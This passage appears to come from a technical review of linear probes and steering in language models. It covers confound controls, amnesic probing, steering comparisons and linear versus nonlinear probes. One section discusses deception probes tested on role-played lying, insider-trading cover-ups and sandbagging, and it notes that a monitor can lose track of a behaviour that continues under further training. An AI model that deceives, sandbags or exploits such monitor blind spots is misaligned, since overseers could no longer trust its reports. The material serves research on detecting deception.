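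As a remedy, Braun compares how probe accuracy changes across layers, because an error that is the same at every layer cancels. The method then subtracts the layer pattern that appears when the probe separates two groups of unseen items. Applied to a model whose training data contained test items 7 or 50 times over, one of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. It rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the subtracted pattern, so the method found no contamination even in this case. (Braun's probes use ridge regression, which also draws a flat boundary.)

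### Shuffled labels and differently built data

Shuffling the labels shows how good a score the fitting procedure produces when there is nothing to find. A permutation test repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on many shuffled versions of the labels. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 199 shuffles matches the real score, p is 0.005. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports an average AUROC of 0.588 for shuffled labels, with one shuffle in twenty exceeding 0.664. The real truth direction scored 0.938, far above that range. A direction that scored 0.62 would have looked better than chance, but shuffled labels often do as well. Each shuffle also needs a newly fitted probe. In Braun's simulations, resampling the test items with one fixed probe gave false alarms up to 9% of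 the time, compared with about 2% when the probe was refitted.

Shuffling the labels does not detect confounds, because it breaks their link to the labels along with the concept's. In the emotion study, the probe scored 10.6% with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance, even though words alone accounted for most of its score on the real labels. Control tasks, described above, serve a related purpose by measuring how much the probe can memorise.

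Testing a probe on data built differently from its training set can expose a confound introduced by how the training set was built. Wang and colleagues trained a grammar probe using artificially damaged sentences, and it also beat text probability on English benchmarks with human judgments. Its scores correlated only weakly with text probability. Success on new data rules out a confound only if the confound no longer tracks the concept in those data, so the choice of test sets matters more than their number.

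### Deception probes

Deception probes need these controls more than most probes do, since nobody can collect a large natural sample of models deceiving people. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built artificial contrasts. One of their probes uses true scientific facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Another uses short role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive somebody. Both are logistic regressions on residual-stream activations.

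In the instruction-based design, the two classes contain the same facts and differ only in the instruction, so the probe may learn "the prompt asked for dishonesty" instead of "this reply is dishonest". Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this possibility for eight earlier probes of truth, lying and deception. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A probe should score the assistant's correct answers above the characters' false ones.

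In that form the prompt gives the label away, because false answers always follow a character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They added three tests in which truth runs against a rival:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the likelier one.
- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
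- For compliance, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one. Values near 0 mean that the probe consistently scores the false answer higher than the true one.

| Training contrast | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
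| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Plain and negated facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

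The instruction-based probe drops from 0.862 to below chance once the prompt no longer predicts the label. The probe trained on two replies to one context hardly changes, as expected, because the context could never predict the label in its paired training data. However, that probe does worst on compliance, at 0.032. Pairing removed the confound in the context but left one in the replies, because the truthful reply was presumably also the one that followed the model's instructions.

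The negated facts that helped against association did not help against compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues also train their new probe on questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that truth and compliance disagree. Its perfect scores on the three rival tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with shared prompts is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on the characters. Passing the known tests still doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned the intended concept. On Gemma 4 31B, the detector from *Did you lie?* (2026), which asks the model whether its last answer was a lie, was almost perfect on all three rival tests but scored 0.171 with shared prompts, so some other confound must be affecting it.

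These tests define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, but deception is broader. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A perfect truth probe would not flag these statements. High detection rates also depend on the threshold. *Did you lie?* replicated a 2025 detector trained on prompted contrast pairs. The original paper reported that the detector caught at least 96% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. The replicated detector caught 73.2% after a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold was corrected.

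### Finding the part that transfers

When a probe fails on new data, it could mean that the activations there lack the concept or that the probe learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations for Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained logistic regression probes on the role-play scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on three other situations from the same work. Two involve insider trading, with the model reporting on its conduct in one and answering a follow-up question about it in the other. The third is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

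They then restricted the activations to their first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. From these they selected a smaller set, starting with none and repeatedly adding the component that most raised AUROC on labelled examples from the target situation, until the gain fell below 0.001. They always fitted the probe's weights on the role-play data. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target.

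| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target situation, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the insider trading follow-up, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. For the other two targets, the role-play data contained directions that transfer almost as well as a probe trained on the target itself, but the ordinary probe put its weight on other directions. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the role-play probe weighted most, transfer was no better than with all dimensions. Keeping the highest-variance components failed on the two harder targets. This fits Kumar and colleagues' result that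 a probe mixes the concept with any other features that widen its margin.

The third row of the table uses target labels to choose the components, so it is an upper bound that a monitor could not reach on a new form of deception. The second row needs no target labels. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast should generalise. Keeping only the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for the insider trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components to check that they represent the contrasts described.

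## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe passes every control for confounds and its score tracks whether statements are true, the model may not use that information to predict the next word. A concept is decodable at a layer if a classifier can predict it from the activations there. The model uses the concept if changing how those activations represent it would change the output.

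Testing a probe on held-out labelled texts can show that a concept is decodable from the activations. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention, because that is a claim about cause and effect. A researcher changes the activation while the model runs, lets the remaining layers finish the computation, and compares the output with that of an unmodified run.

If a toy layer's first coordinate encodes whether a statement is true, its second encodes the topic, and all later layers read only the second, then a probe on the first coordinate classifies truth perfectly, but flipping that coordinate never changes the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests of this kind, in which probes extracted a property with high accuracy although the model's task did not require it.

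A probe can predict the model's own answers even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The activation may hold a copy of a decision computed at another position, and changing the copy may not change the answer.

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers mostly use two interventions. In steering, they add a vector to the activation and check whether the output changes as if the concept had changed. In removal, they erase the concept from the activation and check whether the model gets worse at some task.

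### Removing the concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT needs various grammatical properties to predict words. Their removal procedure, iterative nullspace projection, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vectors, so that this classifier gives the same scores to every word.
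3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until the new classifier is within one point of always guessing the most common label.

The procedure needs many rounds because weight vectors are filters, and deleting the component along a filter can leave much of the concept behind.

"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) uses two controls when deleting a property from the model's representations. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage any deletion of that size does. The second gives the true label back as an extra input and retrains the last step of the model. If word prediction recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

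The table shows the results for BERT's final activations. BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal because they were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
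| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of a property the model uses. Removing it lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to establish much.

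The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm.

### What it means when removal changes nothing

If deleting a concept does not change the output, this suggests that the model does not use the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* accepts this inference when the suppression is thorough. It rejects the reverse inference, that a drop in performance shows the model uses the concept, because the drop can have other causes. Even a valid null result applies only to the layer, position and task tested.

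Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, so that BERT had to predict them from context, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions left it at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. The effect is small, but there was none when the words were visible.

Later layers can rebuild what a researcher deletes from an earlier one, so the choice of layer matters. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, leaving the input words unmasked. Probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points below normal, presumably because those layers drew on nonlinear traces that the linear deletion had missed. If a concept survives in that form, the model can still use it, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model doesn't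 use the concept.

A null result is good evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, but only under two conditions. A new probe, preferably nonlinear, must fail at the layer in question and at later layers, and the concept should be one that helps with the task.

### When the removal itself does the damage

A positive result has the opposite weakness, because the deletion may destroy more than the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests with directions chosen differently. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. Each direction is again a difference of means, so mean projection deletes patterns, whereas the older method deletes filters.

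| Property | Older method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the older method, deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so those two give no evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection needed to delete only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and deleting the same number of random ones did almost nothing. By this test, BERT uses all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested. Fine part of speech accounts for a drop of about 29 points rather than 80. LEACE, an erasure method that combines filter and pattern, gave similar results with somewhat smaller drops.

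Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring the quality of an intervention before interpreting its effect. Separate probes, trained on other data, measure how thoroughly the intervention changed the target concept and how little it changed another concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two measurements, so an intervention that does not change the target scores 0 even if it leaves the other concept intact.

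The test used BERT's choice between "locks" and "lock" after "the boy with the keys". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other concept was the number of the nearest noun. No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that switched the subject from singular to plural were more reliable at all layers than methods that erased its number. This is a reason to prefer steering, which also moves an activation from one value to another, although the test covers one model and two binary concepts.

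### Why the direction matters in steering

Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the output by about g·v, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. The gradient describes how the later layers respond to the activation, as the weights w do for a probe.

In the earlier example, the activation is (c + n, n), the probe's filter is (1, −1) and its pattern is (1, 0). If the later layers read only the first coordinate, then g = (1, 0), and a push of length 1 changes the output by 1 along the pattern and by 0.71 along the filter. If the later layers cancel the noise as the probe does, then g = (1, −1), and the same push changes the output by 1 along the pattern and by 1.41 along the filter.

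The algebra doesn't guarantee that the difference of means steers better than a probe's weight vector. If it does steer better, the later layers respond more to the direction in which ordinary activations move than to how the probe cancels interference.

### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark first worked out which activations to change. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements labelled true or false, followed by a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for it to label. They then replaced single activations in this run with the matching ones from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved towards "true".

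Replacing activations had a strong effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and at later positions where the activation already contained the answer. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model probably represents the statement's truth value at the end of the statement, so they steered the activations there.

They trained probes on their city statements and tested the interventions on Spanish–English translations. For each direction they set the length so that, by the probe's own score, adding the vector turns the average false statement into the average true one. They measured the effect as follows. Let D be the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" in the model's answer, averaged over statements. Then

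normalised indirect effect = (D for false statements after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that steering made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, and steering raises D for false statements to 0.17, the effect is 0.77. Swapping true and false in the formula gives the effect of steering from true to false.

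| Model and training data | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13B, cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 13B, cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 13B, cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70B, cities | Difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

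In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means probe had several times the effect of the logistic regression probe, even though both classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was small, and logistic regression had the larger effect in one of the two directions.

The rule for setting the length explains part of the gap in the smaller model. Under this rule, the logistic regression vector is the projection of the difference of means onto w. Its length is the length of the difference of means times the cosine between the two, so it is always shorter. If the model responded only to the part of this vector that lies along the difference of means, the effect would be multiplied by roughly the square of the cosine. A cosine of about 0.41 would then be enough to reduce the effect from 0.77 to 0.13. The experiment does not show whether a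 longer vector along w would have had as large an effect as the difference of means.

Successful steering along a direction does not prove that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-of-means direction from their control texts with likely and unlikely endings. Probes trained on these texts classified truth poorly, yet steering the 13-billion-parameter model along this direction had an effect of 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false. This is probably because likelihood and truth nearly coincide among the plain translations, so a push towards "likely" looks like a push towards "true".

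### Three probes for one conflict

A developer's system instructions may tell a model to answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 41 such conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only about 10% of trials. The researchers trained three linear probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow.

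The difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 at its best layer. The same vector multiplied by Σ⁻¹, the correction that turns it into a filter, reached 0.97, and logistic regression reached 0.92. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing of the two instructions, and which instruction came from the system scored 0.80. The difference of means barely beat this surface-feature baseline, while the other two probes clearly beat it.

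The three directions were only weakly aligned. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity was 0.022 between the difference of means and its corrected version, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected version and logistic regression. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions average about 0.012.

The paper describes the three directions as geometrically distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane. That cannot be right, because a hyperplane has only one normal direction (apart from its sign). Probes with different weight directions have different boundaries, and these probes also came from three different layers and had different accuracies. Two such probes can still agree on nearly all texts, as the probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) did earlier.

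Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered the model at layer 12 on four conflicts, such as past versus present tense. They counted how often it followed the system instruction, excluding broken text. The filter was needed because in one setting apparent compliance was 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Compliance with the system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
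| Corrected difference of means | 0.156 |
| One logistic regression probe per conflict, used singly | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of those four probes, same strength | 0.395 |
| Average of those four probes, best strength | 0.530 |

The corrected difference of means separated the two outcomes best at this layer but barely steered the model. The average of the four logistic regression directions steered far better than any of them alone. Averaging may help by cancelling the stray part of each weight vector and keeping what the four share. This doesn't fully explain the result, since a single probe trained on all four conflicts together had a high cosine similarity with the average but steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute its weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which dominated its weights.

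The experiment did not include the uncorrected difference of means, so it does not repeat Marks and Tegmark's comparison. It covers one model, and even the best setting failed on two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. Some of the measured compliance is doubtful. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered model wrote in the future tense, which the automatic check accepted as present.

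### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Any sufficiently hard push changes the output, so a fair comparison has to hold the general disturbance constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives nearly the full correction for interference, and a very large λ gives Δ itself. λ is in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

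The toy activation (c + n, n) illustrates the family's effect. With the same noise as before (variance 4 for n and 0.1 for each coordinate), τ is 4.1.

| λ | Direction | Cosine with the difference of means | Accuracy as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.98) | 0.72 | 99% |
| τ | (1, −0.49) | 0.90 | 82% |
| 10τ | (1, −0.09) | 0.996 | 71% |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |

In a real model, the best probe has a nonzero λ because the estimated covariance needs some smoothing, as it does for whitening.

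Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the push, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words over negative words.

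Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the probe's direction was much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

They repeated the comparison for both concepts at ten depths in each model, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the best steering region lay further towards the difference of means than the best probing region did, although the two regions overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer towards the truth.

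Their explanation is mostly geometric. At λ = τ, the direction's cosine with the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. A calculation using only these two quantities predicted where steering would peak in all six cases.

Sentiment looked like a partial exception when the directions were trained on the first 120 words of a review but the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and a closing phrase. The best sentiment probe then steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker trained the directions on the steering prompts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

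Sadeghi and Becker point out that they computed these directions from a formula rather than training them. A trained probe with a weak penalty tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which is not necessarily in the family. Their result therefore supports Marks and Tegmark's finding but does not directly test trained probes.

### The part of the direction that the model uses

A probe's weight vector can contain some directions that affect the model's output and others that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for both in a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one.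 Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

Deleting 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe moved its score about five times as much as the shared features did.

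Some of this gap follows from the design, since features counted as shared only if the output was sensitive to them. The gap was also smaller on held-out statements, where 12% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Still, most of the features that the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answers. The flips did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way.

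Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with the difference of means on 36 datasets of model behaviour. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart along that direction. Separation along the difference of means therefore helps to predict which behaviours a researcher can steer, but the best achievable separation is a poor guide to which vector to add.

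### Interpreting success and failure

If adding a probe's weight vector w changes the output in the expected way, and does so more than a random vector with the same side effect, then later layers respond to something in w. This may be a small part of w, as in Gemma, or a correlated concept, as with likelihood among the Spanish translations. Testing the steering on texts where the intended concept and correlated ones disagree can distinguish these cases.

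Successful steering also doesn't establish that the model relies on the concept when nobody intervenes. Steering can move activations to values that ordinary texts never produce, and later layers may react to those values in ways they normally wouldn't. Removal is a better test of normal reliance because it takes away only what the text put there. The strongest evidence that the model uses the concept therefore combines successful steering with a removal that does more damage than random deletion.

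A failed intervention along a probe's direction is stronger evidence about the direction than about the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, intervening with the difference of means showed that the model does use truth, but logistic regression directions at the same positions had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19. A researcher who had tried only those directions might have decided that the model ignores truth. Failure becomes evidence against use when the difference of means fails too, at several layers and at strengths that visibly disturb the output.

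A probe can detect a behaviour well even if it fails to steer it. The best separator in the study of conflicting instructions predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy but was almost useless for changing it. However, a monitor that reads a by-product of a behaviour works only while the two occur together. If further training or an unusual prompt breaks that link, the behaviour can continue while the probe's score stays low.

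## More expressive probes compared with logistic regression

A logistic regression probe sometimes fails to detect a concept that a more flexible classifier easily detects from the same activations. Many researchers still trust the linear probe more, because a flexible probe may score well by computing something that the model never computes.

### The argument for a flat boundary

The case for linear probes has four steps.

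1. The components of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps. Attention heads and feedforward networks both begin by multiplying h by a matrix, and the final step multiplies h by the unembedding matrix.
2. If a weighted sum of the entries of h gives the concept, then every later component can get at it directly. A concept in any other form needs more computation first.
3. A flexible probe can do that extra computation itself and report a concept that the layer does not yet hold.
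4. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that the model has worked out the concept.

Suppose a model must determine whether the sum of two digits in its prompt is even, and an early layer encodes only whether each digit is odd. A small neural network trained on that layer could combine the two facts and give the right answer before the model has computed it. A linear probe would fail until the layer where the model encodes the answer itself.

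### Objections to each step

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proves that if a feature occurs in more than one context and a linear readout can recover it, the same subspace of the activations carries it in every context. This is because, if the readout is w·h, two activations that give the same result differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the relevant part lies along w. The definition of such a feature assumes that a linear readout works, so the theorem doesn't establish whether truth or deception is a feature of this kind.

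Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 (arithmetic on remainders, with 97 possible answers) and replaced its linear final step with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%, compared with 1% for guessing. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the model had arranged the numbers in a circle. This suggests that a model reliably adopts a linearly readable form only when the next component needs one. In the middle of an ordinary transformer, the next component is often a feedforward network, which is not linear.

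Attention is also partly nonlinear. A head computes how much one position draws on another from the dot product of two linear projections, one from each position. Because this score multiplies activations together, the next layer can respond to some combinations of them that no linear probe can detect.

Some concepts also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. When they moved an activation along the circle of days, the model's answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" changed predictably. In the plane of that circle, a linear probe can only separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest, which allows 44 of the 128 possible labellings. It can separate the weekend from the other days, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the others. The weekend probe would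 score perfectly, but its single weight vector would not show that the seven days form a circle.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several tokens. A probe on one activation can use only the information already present at that position, while an attention head in the next layer can combine information from many earlier positions.

The worry that a flexible probe computes the concept itself also applies to linear probes, but to a lesser degree. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of their made-up tags, although their large network learned far more. The strongest challenge to the argument comes from experiments on a simple combination of two features.

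### Exclusive-or on four points

The exclusive-or of two yes/no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is present. Write each feature as 1 for present and −1 for absent. The four possible activations are then:

- (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have the label 1
- (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which have the label 0

No line separates the two classes. A line can get three of the four points right, for example by labelling everything with h₁ + h₂ below 1 as positive. Logistic regression does not even do that. At w = 0 and b = 0, every output is 0.5, so the error p − y is 0.5 for the two negatives and −0.5 for the two positives. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is the sum of each error times h₁:

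0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) − 0.5·1 − 0.5·(−1) = 0

The slopes for w₂ and b are zero too. Since the loss is convex, this point is the minimum, and the fitted probe outputs 0.5 everywhere.

Adding one input, the product h₁h₂, is enough to solve the task. The product is −1 for both positive examples and 1 for both negative examples, so the logit −3h₁h₂ gives the positives a probability of 0.95 and the negatives 0.05. In the original plane, the probe's decision boundary is the two axes, where h₁h₂ = 0.

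### When the model has already combined the features

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes on language models can recover XORs of features even when the model has no apparent reason to compute them. Marks had set out to confirm the expected result, that linear probes would also fail in these cases.

Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the layer 14 activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop could detect the exclusive-or of speaker and negation, meaning whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains a negation" was true. Their accuracy on held-out statements was perfect or nearly perfect, though a model has no obvious use for this information.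 Marks also shifted the activations for the plain and the negated statements so that both groups had the same mean, which prevents a linear probe from detecting negation on its own. Linear probes could still detect the exclusive-or, so it had its own direction.

The model needs very little to produce such a direction. A neuron that responds only when both features are present, computing max(0, a + b) for two features a and b coded as 1 and −1, is enough, because

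ab = 2·max(0, a + b) − a − b − 1

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the neuron and the two features, and ab is 1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. Marks thinks the most likely explanation is a weaker version of this, in which many features that the model computes for good reasons each correlate slightly with "both present" and a probe adds them up. Marks also shuffled the model's weights and concluded from the results that chance in a large network does not explain the finding. Another researcher replied with a preliminary test on a different model, where probes reached over 90% accuracy on the separate features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, so the strength of the effect may vary.

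The finding weakens the last step of the argument but not the first three. A linearly readable concept is still directly available to later layers. But if a model also makes "Alice or a negation, but not both" available, then availability is weak evidence that the model has a concept in any meaningful sense. Choosing a linear probe prevents the probe from combining features itself, but the probe can still read combinations the model has already made.

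It also gives probes a new way to fail on new data. If the training set contains no negated statements, the exclusive-or of truth and negation always equals truth, and a probe will put weight on both. On negated statements, the exclusive-or is the opposite of truth. The "association" coordinate in the earlier toy example behaves the same way. A feature that never varied in the training data can therefore create a confound, and few people would think to check for one.

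The harm depends on how strongly the model represents the combination. In Marks's data, negation appeared along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, while the exclusive-or of the two appeared only from the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements.

A model cannot do this for every combination of many features. There are 2ⁿ combinations of values for n binary features, and Cover's result implies that a hyperplane in d dimensions can produce every labelling of them only if 2ⁿ is at most d + 1. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the limit is twelve features.

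### Othello and the choice of labels

Othello is a board game played with black and white discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from sequences of Othello moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Small neural networks could do this, but linear probes could not. Editing the activations to change the board that the neural networks read also changed the transformer's predicted moves.

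A model trained on Othello moves seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, because nonlinear probes recovered the board state much better than linear ones. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues relabeled the squares as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, and linear probes could then recover the board state.

The two sets of labels differ by an exclusive-or. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when mt = 1. If the activations hold m along one direction, a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse how it reads that direction every turn, which it can't do. A small neural network can learn the reversal, so it scores well on a concept that the model apparently holds in another form. This exclusive-or evidently isn't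 easy to read linearly from the activations, so Marks's finding does not hold for every model.

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes thus came from how the researchers had labelled the squares. Nonlinear probes had found real information about the board, but because they work about equally well with either set of labels, their results did not reveal the simple rule behind it.

If a second feature might be flipping the label, a simple test is to fit a separate linear probe for each value of that feature. In Othello, that means one probe for positions with black to move and another for positions with white to move. If both probes do well and their weight vectors point in roughly opposite directions, a better label is probably the original one multiplied by the second feature. The test requires guessing the feature, which was easy in a game with two players but would be much harder for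 something like deception.

### Formulas and boundaries of the rivals

Each rival to logistic regression replaces the logit w·h + b with something else, and most keep the sigmoid and the cross-entropy loss.

| Probe | Logit | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | w·h + b | One flat hyperplane |
| Quadratic | hᵀQh + w·h + b | A curved surface, such as an ellipsoid |
| Small neural network | u·max(0, Wh + c) + b | Flat pieces joined at angles |
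| Kernel | Σᵢ aᵢK(h, hᵢ) + b | Almost any shape, depending on the training examples hᵢ |
| Attention | Σₜ αₜ(v·hₜ) + b | Flat only if the token weights αₜ stay fixed |
| Sparse probe on autoencoder features | Σ wᵢzᵢ(h) + b, over k chosen features | Flat pieces that change where a feature switches on |

A quadratic probe adds the squares and products of coordinates, which are enough to represent exclusive-or. It also has the right form when the two classes are normally distributed with different covariances, because the log odds are then quadratic. For d = 4,096, the quadratic terms add about 8.4 million weights to the 4,097 parameters of logistic regression.

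A small neural network with one hidden layer learns its own extra inputs. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so the boundary is flat except where it bends at points where a unit switches on or off. With 100 hidden units and d = 4,096, the network has about 410,000 parameters.

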